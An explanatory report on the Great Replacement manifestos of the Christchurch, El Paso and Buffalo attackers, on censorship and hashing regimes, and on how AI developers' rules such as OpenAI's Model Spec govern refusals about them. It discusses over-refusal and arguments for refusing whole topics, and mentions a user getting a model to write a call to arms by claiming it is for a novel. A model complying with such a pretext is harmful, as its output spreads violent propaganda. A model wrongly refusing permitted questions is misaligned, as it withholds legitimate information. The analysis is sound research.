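# Terrorist manifestos that invoke the Great Replacement, and what AI models should refuse because of them

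## The three attacks, their manifestos and the idea they share

The Great Replacement is a conspiracy theory that elites, whom believers often identify as Jewish, are deliberately replacing white populations with non-white immigrants. Between March 2019 and May 2022, three men who believed it murdered 84 people: 51 at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, 23 at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, and 10 at a grocery store in Buffalo, New York. Each man released a manifesto, a text that an attacker publishes around the time of an attack to justify it and inspire others to copy it. All three manifestos based their arguments on the Great Replacement.

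Until recently, these manifestos mainly concerned police, terrorism researchers and website moderators. They now also concern the companies that build language models, the AI systems that write and rework text on request. A user can ask a model to write like the Christchurch attacker as easily as to explain why he killed, and the companies train their models to decline some of these requests. Whether the attacks justify refusing, and which requests, depends first on what the three men believed and wrote.

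### The Great Replacement

The French writer Renaud Camus gave the theory its name. Bellaiche (2023), in *Imagined Threats*, a history of conspiracy theories about population, dates the name to 2011. Baumgartner (2025), in *Where did the white people go?*, a study of five terrorist manifestos, notes that sources differ on whether it was 2011 or 2012. Writing about France, Camus claims that Muslim and African immigrants and their descendants cannot or will not adopt French culture. He says they have more children than the "indigenous" French and will eventually replace them, while "replacist" elites, as he calls them, encourage and hide the process. Camus's complaint is about culture, a point Bellaiche stresses, and Jews are not its main target.

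A related, older American idea is called "white genocide". David Lane, a neo-Nazi imprisoned for crimes he committed as a member of the terrorist group The Order, set it out in a short manifesto in 1988. Unlike Camus, who thinks in terms of culture, Lane thought in terms of race. He believed that mixed marriages and non-white immigration would make white people extinct, and claimed that Jews had planned this and were working through Western governments that he believed they controlled.

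Both men had predecessors. The American sociologist Edward Ross wrote about "race suicide" in 1901, and in 1927 François Coty, the director of *Le Figaro*, accused an "occult government" of deciding to replace the French race with another. Baumgartner distinguishes race suicide from white genocide by who was blamed. People who feared race suicide blamed white people for having too few children, whereas Lane and his followers blamed Jews. By 2017 the French and American ideas had merged. White nationalists marching in Charlottesville, Virginia, that year chanted "Jews will not replace us", which Bellaiche reads as combining Lane's accusation with Camus's vocabulary.

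People who use the theory's language do not all assert the same thing. One part of the theory is the demographic claim that the white share of the population is falling because of immigration and differences in birth rates. Census data can test this claim, and it is true for some countries and periods. Camus goes further and presents the change as inevitably fatal to the nation, which Bellaiche criticizes as an exaggeration.

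Proponents of the theory also claim that somebody has planned the change, or is at least promoting it in secret, to destroy the people who live there now. This claim of a deliberate plot makes the Great Replacement a conspiracy theory. The first claim does not imply a plot. The writers on race suicide, for example, worried about birth rates without supposing that anyone had arranged them.

The third claim is that the newcomers are enemies, usually called "invaders". This does not follow from the other two either, since a person could believe in a scheming government and still see immigrants as its instruments, or even its victims. But it is probably the most important part of the theory in motivating violence, because someone who believes it can see a family in a supermarket as an occupying force.

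The theory has spread well beyond people who would kill for it. Baumgartner cites an October 2022 poll in which nearly a third of Americans accepted at least some of its tenets, and a *New York Times* count showing that the television host Tucker Carlson referred to some form of replacement more than 400 times in five years. Accepting "some of its tenets" can mean very different things, and someone who accepts only the claim about demographic change is far from agreeing with the El Paso attacker.

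### Christchurch, El Paso and Buffalo

On 15 March 2019 a 28-year-old Australian attacked Masjid an-Nur and the Linwood Islamic Centre in Christchurch while worshippers were praying. He killed 51 people, wounded 40 more and broadcast the attack live online. According to the Royal Commission of Inquiry's report, *Ko tō tātou kāinga tēnei* (2020), he emailed a 74-page manifesto to New Zealand's Parliamentary Service, politicians and journalists eight minutes before he began. He pleaded guilty, and in August 2020 he received life imprisonment without parole. No New Zealand court had imposed that sentence before, according to the Royal Commission.

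The Christchurch attacker took his manifesto's title from Renaud Camus. The fullest short account of its argument is *The New Zealand terrorist's manifesto*, an analysis from START, a consortium of terrorism researchers at the University of Maryland. It finds a coherent story in a text that press coverage had treated as rambling or as a prank on its readers. The manifesto claims that white nations are in decline because white people have few children and Muslims are arriving in large numbers. It describes this decline as a slow war in which Muslims are the invaders and birth rates and immigration laws are the weapons. The attacker quoted the papal speech that launched the First Crusade and invoked the siege of Vienna in 1683 to present people at Friday prayers in 2019 as the latest wave of a thirteen-century assault.

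The Christchurch attacker explicitly mentioned Jews only twice in his text, and wrote that he had no quarrel with Jews who lived in Israel and did his people no harm. He gave "traitors" the role that Lane gave to Jews. He used forms of that word 21 times and applied it to elected officials, business leaders, unnamed charities and the political left. However, START's analyst notes that a passing reference to "cultural Marxists" may be a thinly disguised antisemitic conspiracy theory.

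Less than five months later, on 3 August 2019, a 21-year-old white Texan shot shoppers at the Cielo Vista Walmart in El Paso, killing 23 and injuring 22. (Early accounts give 22 dead in El Paso and 50 in Christchurch because a wounded victim in each city died later.) According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Sentenced to 90 Consecutive Life Sentences for 2019 Mass Shooting*, he admitted that he uploaded a manifesto minutes before the attack, meant to kill everyone he shot, and chose a border city to frighten Mexicans and other Hispanic people out of coming to the United States. A federal court sentenced him in 2023. A Texas court added further life terms in April 2025, which, as ASIS International's *El Paso Gunman Sentenced to Life in Prison, Closing the Case* reports, ended the prosecution.

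The El Paso attacker's text ran to four pages. Bridge Initiative's *The Manifesto of the El Paso Terrorist* (2019) lists six chapters, including one on political reasons and one on economic reasons. He called the attack a response to a "Hispanic invasion of Texas" and claimed to be defending his country from "cultural and ethnic replacement". He used "invasion" for Hispanic Americans in Texas, where the New Zealand attacker had used it for Muslims, and very little else in the argument had to change. He blamed the supposed invasion on both main American parties and the corporations he believed controlled them. He did not explicitly accuse Jews.

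The Buffalo gunman blamed a different culprit. The Hill's *New York AG says Buffalo shooter was radicalized by fringe websites* reports that on 14 May 2022 the 18-year-old white man shot 13 people at a grocery store in a majority-Black part of the city, killing ten. All ten were Black. The gunman too broadcast his attack, and he had posted a 180-page manifesto, much of it copied from the Christchurch text.

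Yet he wrote more about Jews than about the Black people he killed. *The Buffalo Attack*, an analysis of the manifesto from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, found that the first 57 pages give his motives and that most of this is antisemitic. The researchers also ran the text through software that scores how central a term is to a narrative, from 0 to 1. "Jews" scored 0.997 and "black man" 0.17. Baumgartner counts thirty pages in a single section on Jews, a sixth of the document.

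According to Bellaiche, he wrote in the manifesto that Jews were the organisers of replacement but could wait, while the "replacers" were more urgent because they had more children. He attacked Black shoppers because he counted the Black residents of Buffalo among these replacers, and thus as immigrants. This is absurd, since most Black Americans descend from people who were in the country before the great European migrations of the nineteenth century. But it shows how little the theory depends on actual immigration, because a believer who accepts the third claim can apply it to whichever group he already hates.

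Of the five attackers Baumgartner studied, two targeted the supposed planners of the replacement: the Norwegian who killed 77 people in 2011, most of them at a summer camp of the Labour Party's youth wing, and the man who attacked a synagogue in Poway, California, in April 2019. The Christchurch, El Paso and Buffalo attackers targeted the supposed newcomers. Only the Poway and Buffalo attackers explicitly blamed Jews for the replacement, so the theory's usual definition, which includes that accusation, doesn't fit the Christchurch and El Paso manifestos.

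### The manifesto as a form

The three manifestos differ greatly in length and somewhat in style, but they are recognisably alike. *Testament to Murder* (Ware, 2020) compared six far-right manifestos, including those from Christchurch and El Paso, and found that all six presented the attack as self-defence and a last resort, and called on others to attack.

The parts of each manifesto follow a definite order. The writer opens with a grievance, telling the demographic claim as a story of dispossession. He then names an enemy, usually both the people who are arriving and the traitors or plotters who let them in. Next he justifies violence with the three claims of the Great Replacement. If the change will destroy his people, the stakes are as high as they can be. If those in power planned it, voting is useless; the El Paso attacker wrote that peaceful means had become nearly impossible. And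 if the newcomers are an invading army, killing them counts as defence, whatever their age. Even on the writer's own terms, the conclusion depends on all three claims. He ends by calling on others to imitate the attack he is about to commit.

Some of the attackers wanted to do more than inspire imitators. The Christchurch attacker hoped that his choice of weapon would worsen the dispute over guns in the United States and help push the country towards a racial civil war. This thinking is called accelerationism, the belief that white supremacists should use violence to hasten social collapse so that a white state can follow.

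The manifestos vary greatly in how much practical instruction they contain. Everything after the first 57 pages of the Buffalo document, about two thirds of the whole, concerns the plan of attack. The El Paso attacker devoted one short chapter out of six to equipment. The practical material is separable from the ideology, and a reader could find either without the other.

The manifestos also cover subjects that need not involve race, such as the environment and economics. The Christchurch attacker called himself an eco-fascist, and START's analyst describes at least a page of what the attacker termed green nationalism. The attacker blamed environmental damage on the growth of non-white populations and proposed killing as the remedy. Ware finds an environmental theme in the El Paso manifesto too, where the attacker complained that a ruined environment would burden future generations. The Christchurch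 attacker wanted higher minimum wages, stronger unions and a ban on goods made without regard for nature or workers' dignity. The Buffalo attacker wrote that corporations bring in immigrants because they need cheap labour.

Out of context, several of these complaints could appear in the programme of an ordinary left-wing or right-wing party. They are dangerous because each one is used in the manifestos to blame the same group of people and to justify the same proposal for dealing with them.

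Scholars disagree about how much the texts share beyond this core. Baumgartner finds misogyny in all five manifestos he studied: hostility to feminism, a longing for traditional families, and white men cast as the protectors of white women. ICCT's researchers found almost nothing about women or feminism in the Buffalo text apart from the opening discussion of birth rates. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Baumgartner counts the passages the Buffalo attacker took from the Christchurch manifesto, as well as his claims about Black men and rape, while ICCT's researchers seem to have been asking what distinguished this manifesto from earlier ones.

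Manifestos of this kind also use humour. The Christchurch attacker scattered internet jokes through his text, and the Buffalo attacker included dozens of memes, the captioned images that people copy and alter online. START's analyst says the jokes draw coverage, distract readers from the ideology, and make racism look less serious than it is. The Christchurch attacker himself described jokes as a way to attract young people before showing them what the movement really wanted. Humour also makes such material harder for both people and machines to recognise, because a passage can spread a manifesto's ideas without sounding like a manifesto.

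Some extremist writing that has inspired killers is not a manifesto. *The Turner Diaries*, a 1978 novel about a race war in America, has influenced the perpetrators of more than 200 killings, by a count that Ware cites, but he does not class it as a manifesto in the traditional sense. Baumgartner leaves out the man who murdered eleven people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018, because he had spread his views over many social media posts and never compiled them. A manifesto in the strict sense accompanies an attack, which draws readers to it. In this report, "manifesto-style text" means new writing that imitates a manifesto by naming a group as an existential enemy and presenting violence against it as justified or admirable, whether or not anyone has attacked or intends to.

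### How a model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, and at that stage it will continue a racist tract about as readily as a recipe. Developers then write rules for its behavior and train it further on example conversations, rewarding answers that follow the rules, until it tends to decline requests the rules exclude. A refusal, which means declining all or part of a request whether or not the model offers something else, is therefore a learned habit rather than the result of checking a list, and the model may badly handle a case unlike its examples. Many developers add classifiers, separate programs that score requests or answers for, say, violent extremism, and block those that score above a set threshold. Developers can also warn or ban people whose requests over time suggest that they are producing propaganda. Classifiers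 and bans work only while the developer, or another company that chooses to use them, is running the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it outside its developer's monitoring, which leaves only the training as a safeguard, and a user with modest skill can often remove that training too.

Such a system can make two kinds of error. It can wrongly comply, for instance by writing a new call to arms for someone who says it is for a novel and then posts it as his own. It can also wrongly refuse, as when a teacher asks what the Buffalo attacker believed and the model declines because of the subject, although its developer's rules allow the question. Researchers call this over-refusal. A plainer name is "wrongful refusal", which covers any case in which a model declines a request that its developer's rules permit. For a given classifier, reducing one error increases the other.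 If the developer lowers the threshold for blocking, the classifier stops more propaganda but also more history lessons, and raising the threshold lets more of both through. A better classifier or a better-trained model can reduce both errors, but until one exists, someone has to decide how many wrongful refusals to accept in order to stop more propaganda.

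## The view that the texts should be kept out of circulation

Some people would accept many wrongful refusals to stop a little propaganda. Their case begins with the attackers' wish to spread their ideas. The Classification Office's *Notice of Decision Under Section 38(1)*, which banned the Christchurch manifesto in New Zealand, records that the attacker used his last forum post before the attack to ask followers to spread his message. The Norwegian attacker of 2011 regarded his attack as publicity for his manifesto, according to the Classification Office's *Notice of Decision under Section 38(1)* (2021), which banned that text too. If such men kill partly to gain readers, then anyone who passes on their texts, even in disgust, helps them reach that goal.

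Suppression could also prevent far more harm than it causes. Nearly everyone who opens a manifesto finds it repellent or dull, and people who want the texts suppressed don't deny this. Suppose one reader in a million acts on such a text and kills as many people as the Christchurch attacker did. Then 51 people would die for every million readers, while the other 999,999 would lose little without the text, since they could learn about the attack from a newspaper. The rate is invented, and nobody knows the real one. The argument works with any rate above zero, provided that the loss to everyone else is small and there is some reason to think suppression would keep the text from at least a few of the readers who would act. Whether manifestos do cause attacks has to be judged from the evidence on imitation.

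Some supporters also argue that far-right and Islamist propaganda should be treated consistently. In 2021 the Classification Office consulted religious and minority groups, academics, technology companies and a survivor of the Norwegian attack. One complaint was that people defend far-right propaganda on free-speech grounds that they do not extend to Islamist propaganda. New Zealand had banned the magazines of Islamic State and al-Qaeda years earlier, and the censors considered them very similar in function to the far-right material.

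### Denying killers fame

Tom and Caren Teves lost their son in the 2012 shooting at a cinema in Aurora, Colorado. They founded No Notoriety, a campaign that asks news organisations to give victims more prominence than killers. In 2017 two criminologists, Lankford and Madfis, defended the idea in *Don’t Name Them, Don’t Show Them, But Report Everything Else*. They cite 24 offenders who plainly wanted fame, and a finding that such offenders kill and wound more than twice as many people as other active shooters. News organisations give more coverage to attacks with more victims, so a man who wants to be famous has a reason to kill more people, which he would lose if no killer became famous. According to The Independent, Lankford has since estimated that seven mass killers received free coverage worth about $75 million.

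Yet Lankford and Madfis would withhold very little. They ask the media not to publish the names or pictures of killers, past or present, and to report everything else "in as much detail as desired". They expressly include killers' beliefs and writings, because researchers depend on news reports and because relatives who know the warning signs have prevented attacks. They think No Notoriety may have been too ambitious in trying to shift all attention away from the killers. In *Media Coverage of Mass Killers*, they count 149 experts who have asked for the same thing as they do.

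The argument has two weaknesses when applied to manifestos. Lankford and Madfis do not estimate how many attacks their policy would prevent, and the fact that fame-seekers are deadlier does not show that they would not attack if nobody published their names. Many of their examples are also school shooters with no political programme, whereas an ideological killer may care more about having his argument read than about being known. If so, a newspaper that hides his name but prints his manifesto gives him most of what he wanted. This is a reason to withhold the text as well, but Lankford and Madfis do not take their argument that far.

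### New Zealand's ban

On 23 March 2019, eight days after the Christchurch attack, the Classification Office declared the manifesto "objectionable", which made it illegal to possess or distribute without permission. The law applies the term to publications that deal with matters such as crime, cruelty or violence in a way that makes their availability "likely to be injurious to the public good". The censors expected three harms. Susceptible readers might copy the attack, or at least absorb its hatred. Would-be attackers could find some guidance on targets and means in the text. Its circulation also made the author notorious, which set an example for others who wanted notoriety. The office conceded that the text would probably not persuade most adults, but banned it because a small number might act on it.

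The censors wrote that they did not base the ban on hate speech or extreme political opinion. To explain the difference, they used the American scholar Susan Benesch's account of "dangerous speech" and found all five of the signs she looks for: an influential speaker, a susceptible audience, a setting ripe for violence, a medium that reaches that audience, and a message that presents violence against some group as self-defence. *Mein Kampf* remains legal in New Zealand, and in the Classification Office's *Christchurch attacks classification information* (2019) the censors explain that they cannot ban a book merely because it advocates abhorrent politics.

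New Zealand's censors did not ban every manifesto. In August 2019, as a review board upheld the Christchurch ruling, Chief Censor David Shanks chose not to examine the documents from the El Paso attack and others that summer, because they did not seem to contain everything that had made the Christchurch text so dangerous in New Zealand. The censors did ban the Buffalo text, whose author named the Christchurch attack as a direct influence. The Classification Office's *Buffalo mass shooting livestream and ‘manifesto’ permanently banned* (2022) announced the final ban within five weeks. Announcing a ban also advertises the text, but a secret ban would make criminals of people who did not know they were breaking the law. The censors call this a "classification paradox", and have left some obscure documents alone because of it.

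Possessing the manifesto carries up to ten years in prison, as Peters (2019) reported for the World Socialist Web Site, and distributing it up to fourteen. Shanks told even reporters and academics to destroy their copies and apply for an exemption, according to RNZ's *Chief censor defends classifying manifesto objectionable*. The censors had considered a restricted classification, which would have opened the text to researchers, analysts and journalists as a class. They rejected it because they had banned comparable terrorist material outright and feared that a special category would create uncertainty. Price (2019), in *Censor right, but for the wrong reasons*, notes that the barrister Graeme Edgeler thought the ban too broad and would have preferred the restricted classification.

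The censors have granted exemptions freely. The Classification Office's *Official Information Act request* (2022) lists every exemption from January 2017 to early February 2022, for films as well as texts. The censors granted 63 and declined two. Of the 63, 47 covered the Christchurch manifesto: 28 for academic research, seven for news outlets or blogs, and the rest for purposes such as court cases, books and documentaries. An application cost NZ$102.20. Successful applicants typically had to keep the file on a password-protected device in a locked place, make no copies, and delete it after a year. Almost all the conditions concern custody of the file rather than what the holder may write about it, though one broadcaster agreed to have senior managers approve any reference to the document.

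### Prosecutions in Britain

British law has no equivalent list of forbidden texts, and prosecutors rely on general terrorism offences. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to possess information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. In 2008 the Court of Appeal held that the information must offer practical help, and that the section does not cover a document that merely encourages terrorism. A manifesto that includes instructions is therefore illegal to possess without a reasonable excuse, while one that contains only ideology generally is not. In 2021 a London jury convicted a Metropolitan Police officer of several offences, including possession of the Norwegian attacker's manifesto, which gives tactical and practical advice to imitators. Since 2019 the Act has expressly recognised journalism and academic research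 as reasonable excuses.

Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 makes it an offence to distribute a publication that readers are likely to take as encouragement to terrorism, if the distributor intends that effect or is reckless about it. Encouragement includes glorifying past attacks in a way that invites imitation. The Act covers new material as well as existing texts. In January 2023 a judge in Manchester sentenced a Derbyshire teenager to eleven and a half years, chiefly for making videos that celebrated far-right killers and urged viewers to follow their example.

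### The Christchurch Call and digital fingerprints

National laws do little about files on foreign servers, so New Zealand also sought promises from the companies that host them. On 15 May 2019, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern and President Emmanuel Macron of France launched the Christchurch Call in Paris. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Eight companies & 17 govts. support Christchurch Call* lists the original supporters as eight companies, 17 governments and the European Commission. The Call consists of "collective, voluntary commitments". MFAT's *Christchurch Call to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online adopted* includes among them tools to prevent the upload of terrorist material and reviews of the algorithms that recommend it. The supporters also promised to respect freedom of expression.

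The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that four technology companies founded in 2017, handles much of the technical work. When a member company finds a terrorist video or document, it computes a hash, a string of numbers that identifies the file but can't be used to rebuild it, and adds the hash to a shared list. Other members compare new uploads with the list, and each company decides under its own rules what to do about a match. At first the list consisted largely of hashes of Islamist videos and images. Culliford (2021) reported GIFCT's decision to add attackers' manifestos, and GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) requires that such material itself advocate violence.

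The list held about 2.4 million hashes by the end of 2025, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). Only about 200 of the distinct items behind them were texts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, joined that year, though the companies that use the list are mostly concerned with what their users upload. The system is still in regular use, and GIFCT (2026) opened it to video and images of an attack in San Diego on 19 May 2026.

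### What the view implies for a model

People who hold this view would want a model never to reproduce or translate the manifestos. Its training text may include long passages of them, and if it recites them on request, it acts as another copy, but without a file that anyone could fingerprint. A translation gives the attacker readers who could not have understood the original.

The case for refusing to write imitations is less direct. New Zealand's censors thought that the Christchurch text owed much of its authority to its link with the murders. A model's imitation has no massacre behind it and no author seeking fame, so the argument from notoriety gives no reason to refuse it. The remaining danger is that the imitation will persuade some reader. Supporters of wide refusal think this is enough, since the new text would name the same enemies and justify killing them on the same grounds. They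 can also point out that digital fingerprints only match known files and their near copies, so they would miss a new text.

Summaries call for caution rather than a flat rule. The censors observed that 74 pages take effort to read, which puts some distance between the reader and the contents. A clear one-page version in the attacker's voice would remove that distance and could be better propaganda than the original. A model following this view would therefore still answer the question, but it would attribute the claims to the attacker, correct the false ones, leave out targets and methods, and refer to him by the place he attacked instead of by name.

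### From a document to a subject

A stricter supporter of this view would have the model decline the whole subject, which can be called refusal by topic. The best argument for this is that a model can't vet its users as New Zealand's censors vet applicants. The censors know who holds an exemption, why he wants the document and where he keeps it. A model has only what the user types, and a would-be attacker can claim to be a student. If the model cannot tell attackers from students, perhaps it should treat everyone as New Zealand treats a person who has not applied for an exemption.

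But New Zealanders without an exemption are barred only from the manifesto itself. They can read about the attacker's beliefs, discuss them in class and write about them without permission. The censors' 13-page ruling, which is free to download, describes the manifesto part by part, explains its jokes and quotes from it. Shanks told journalists that quoting excerpts might not in itself break the law, although he urged them to be careful, and he defended the exemptions by saying that reporters and academics would "inform the public in a considered way". An AI model that refused to explain why the Christchurch attacker killed 51 people would be stricter than New Zealand law, which makes it a crime to own his manifesto.

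The reasons for banning the document also do not apply to explaining the attack. The censors objected to calls for violence, guidance for attackers and fame for the author, and an explanation need contain none of these. To extend the ban from the document to the subject, a supporter must also argue that explanation is itself dangerous, perhaps because it introduces the Great Replacement to people who would never have heard of it. This concern has some merit, and it is why the censors avoid publicising obscure texts. It might justify a model in not raising the subject unprompted, but it is a poor reason to refuse a user who has already asked about Christchurch.

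### The contrast with American law

Most of the large developers are American, and American law would not permit a ban like New Zealand's. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. It held that a state may punish advocacy of violence only when the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973) the Court added that urging illegal action at "some indefinite future time" does not meet the test. A manifesto usually does not meet the imminence requirement, because it is written for strangers who may read it years later. Other laws prohibit making threats and helping designated foreign terrorist groups, but an American can generally own, republish and praise all three manifestos without committing a crime. The White House cited freedom of expression when it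 declined to endorse the Christchurch Call in 2019, and the United States joined only in 2021.

The *Brandenburg* test limits governments, however, and companies can still refuse to host or write whatever they choose. American platforms remove manifestos that no legislature in the country could ban. Supporters of wide refusal think the limit on government makes the companies' decisions more important, since nobody else in the United States has the power to keep the texts out of circulation.

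## The view that models should refuse propaganda and answer the rest

American law leaves the choice to the companies, so their own rules largely determine what a model will write about Christchurch. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published detailed rules that take a middle course. It wants its models to explain extremist movements to anyone who asks but to refuse all requests to write propaganda. This is refusal by purpose, which means declining a request because of what the requested text would do if somebody used it. A leaflet recruiting for a terrorist group may contain many of the same facts as an encyclopedia entry on the group, but the leaflet would win recruits if it worked, while the entry would only inform its readers.

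What matters here is the purpose of the text, which is separate from what the user intends to do with it. A graduate student may want a recruiting leaflet only to study it, but the leaflet would still recruit people if someone else got hold of it. The companies' rules sometimes depend on the text's purpose and sometimes on the user's intention.

### OpenAI's rule on extremist agendas

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, gives each rule a level of authority. Users can override the weakest rules implicitly, as when a request for a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. The strongest rules, which OpenAI calls root rules, bind everyone, including businesses that build products on the model. One root rule is "Do not contribute to extremist agendas that promote violence."

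On this view, a model must not create content that "praises, endorses, or aids" an agenda of this kind. It may still discuss such agendas factually, or to criticize or discourage them, in settings such as news reporting, historical analysis and education. "Aids" is the broadest of the three verbs, because a plan for distributing leaflets could help a movement without praising it.

OpenAI illustrates the rule with four exchanges. In the simplest, a user asks about ISIS, the Islamic State group, and the model gives facts about the group's origins, its beliefs and the people it has killed.

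In another, the user wants a pamphlet that will persuade young people to join ISIS. The model should decline and offer to explain how such pamphlets use a story of "us" against "them", a promise of belonging and a push for quick action. It can also describe the warning signs of recruitment and suggest ways for families and teachers to respond. In OpenAI's example of a wrong answer, the model disavows ISIS and then writes the pamphlet anyway. The company says the content is disallowed "even with a disclaimer". That must be right if the rule is about what a text does, because the user can delete the disclaimer before printing the pamphlet.

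The user in the next exchange is thinking of joining ISIS because its supporters say they defend traditions. OpenAI wants the model to calm and discourage him without lecturing. The answer it marks as wrong neutrally describes the stages people typically go through before joining. A criminology student could reasonably expect that answer, so the rule here depends on the state of the user and hardly at all on the text. OpenAI's preferred reply is not very good either, because it doesn't address the claim about traditions, which is the only reason he gave. It lists the governments and bodies that designate ISIS as a terrorist organisation, warns of legal consequences and suggests talking to someone he trusts.

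The last exchange is the closest to a request about a manifesto. A user asks for an example of propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites" and asks why it is harmful. The right answer quotes a line from an antisemitic leaflet of the 1930s, labels it as propaganda and explains how it dehumanises people. The wrong answer quotes the same line, dates it to the 1930s and adds that the slogan was common at the time. That answer is factual, and the rule permits factual discussion, so the example is stricter than the rule's wording. The answer may fail only because it omits the explanation the user asked for, but OpenAI's comment that it lacks context and critical framing suggests that a model should criticise a hateful quotation, not just date it.

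The rule does not mention manifestos, and three of its four examples concern a large, named organisation designated as terrorist, whereas the Christchurch, El Paso and Buffalo attackers each acted alone. The rule still clearly prohibits manifesto-style text, since such text endorses violence against a group, and clearly permits an account of what the three men believed.

An essay that asserts the Great Replacement without calling for violence is harder to classify. Many people who would never hurt anyone accept part of the theory, so it is not straightforwardly an agenda that promotes violence, though three murderers drew a violent agenda from it. OpenAI's next rule covers some of these essays. It forbids hateful content about protected groups, including language that "demeans or dehumanizes" them, and in one example the model declines to list reasons for putting Christians in camps. An essay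 that calls immigrants invaders, or blames Jews for a plot, would probably break this rule. An essay that blames unnamed elites in polite language might break neither rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a user can override the model's default of truthfulness with an explicit instruction, so that default would not necessarily stop the essay either.

The rules also don't mention fiction. OpenAI's rule on erotica and gore allows them in artistic contexts, but its rule on extremism doesn't mention such contexts, and a killer's speech in a novel is not a "discussion" of his agenda in any ordinary sense.

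Such gaps matter more because the rules are meant to be complete. When OpenAI revised the Spec in early 2025, it intended the section containing these rules to cover every reason its models should have for refusing, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Refusing a request that breaks none of the rules is therefore a mistake. Without such a list, nobody outside the company could say with much confidence which refusals are wrong.

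### Text that the user supplies

A separate root rule covers transforming text that the user has pasted in or uploaded. OpenAI wants its models to accept "limited requests" to translate, paraphrase, summarise, classify, format or correct such text, even if the result is restricted or sensitive content that the model would otherwise decline to produce. The model may use only what the user provided. It may not fill in missing parts, make dangerous details more precise, or fetch a forbidden text when the user gives only its title or a link.

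OpenAI justifies the exception by arguing that it adds little risk, meaning harm that existing texts and tools don't already make possible. The user already has the text, so giving it back in another form changes little, and ordinary software can translate it or check its spelling. Some people who need this help are also doing useful work, such as moderators who sort through extremist posts for a platform. If the added risk is close to nothing and the benefit is real, the model should help.

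The first step of this argument is weaker for propaganda than for OpenAI's own examples, which are translating a tourist's question about cannabis into German and turning a directory of former students into a spreadsheet. Propaganda does its harm through other readers. A man who reads German gains nothing from an English translation of a German pamphlet, but the translation gives his English-speaking followers a text they did not already have in any usable form. OpenAI can still use the second step to reply that his followers could have used a free translation tool. But then the exception depends on how much better the model is than that tool, rather than on what the user already has.

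It is unclear whether the exception covers extremist text. OpenAI applies it only to "restricted or sensitive content" and adds that its other prohibitions stay in force. It gives erotica and gore as examples of sensitive content. The extremism rule comes shortly after the sensitive content heading, which suggests that extremist text is also sensitive content. But Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists the extremism rule separately. It summarises restricted content as hazardous information and personal data, and sensitive content as erotica and gore. On his reading, the exception would not override the extremism rule.

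Whether extremist text counts as sensitive makes little difference for summaries and classification. The extremism rule already permits factual discussion, which includes a summary that attributes a manifesto's claims to its author and a label such as "violent extremism". The question does matter for translation and editing. A faithful translation of a manifesto repeats its praise of murder. If extremist text counts as sensitive, the model should produce the translation. Otherwise, it should probably decline unless the translation serves some analysis.

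Requests for editing give a reason to prefer the narrower reading. Suppose a man has drafted his own manifesto and wants the grammar corrected. He already has the text, correcting grammar is on OpenAI's list, and the model wouldn't need to add any claims. If the exception covered extremist text, the model should help him, which OpenAI almost certainly doesn't intend. The word "aids" in the extremism rule prohibits that help, but only if the rule still applies to text the user supplies. The narrower reading disadvantages people such as a moderator who needs an exact translation of a post in a language she can't read.

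OpenAI states that its rules on restricted and sensitive content have no "good cause" exception, and that a model should not supply new disallowed material even for research that appears legitimate. If extremist text falls under those rules, researchers building a classifier could have a model label real propaganda, but not write new examples to train the classifier on.

### The changes of autumn 2026

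The wording quoted above comes from the October 2025 Model Spec, which OpenAI replaced on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the change as a reorganisation around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm still includes respecting firm safety boundaries. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. He found no change in OpenAI's "red-line" principles, which include never letting its models facilitate terrorism. The rule on extremist agendas has therefore probably survived in substance.

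A new subsection is relevant to refusal by purpose because it explains how a model should use earlier conversations, stored memories and other context to work out what a person intends. If a model remembers that a user has spent a month planning history lessons, it has much better evidence of why she is asking about Buffalo than the question alone provides. Mowshowitz complains, though, that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. The same is true of the older examples on extremism, such as refusing to write a recruiting pamphlet for ISIS.

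A day later OpenAI announced a policy that does not fit well with refusal by purpose. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and the people who committed them, even if the detail is available elsewhere online. It will not reconstruct attacks and will avoid comparing in detail how much harm they did. The limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". People can still ask how an attack affected victims and communities, and how to recognise warning signs.

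OpenAI had taken a more permissive line in April, when it said in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it aimed to allow neutral questions about violence for factual, historical, educational or preventive reasons, while leaving out operational detail that could help an attacker. The refusal to describe how an attacker got his weapons follows from that policy, but the refusal to compare attacks by the harm they did does not, since a death toll doesn't help anyone plan an attack. That refusal makes more sense as a way to deny killers a ranking, which is the concern of the No Notoriety campaign. A limit that applies even to material already online cannot be justified by added risk, at least not the kind that justifies the transformation exception.

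It is uncertain how far the new limits restrict questions about ideology. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), a close paraphrase of the announcement, lists the weapons and equipment used, how the attacker obtained them, and comparisons of scale, but not beliefs. Even so, a model that has learned to give less detail about attackers may well say less about why they attacked. A teacher who wanted to explain the El Paso manifesto would then get a less detailed answer than the Spec entitles her to.

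### Rules for customers and rules for models

The Model Spec governs what a model does, but most developers also publish a usage policy, which governs what customers may do with it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using the company's services for "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence", but do not mention propaganda, praise of attackers or manifestos. OpenAI's list of changes in this version covers matters such as the training of other models, the protection of children and national security work, but not the line on terrorism.

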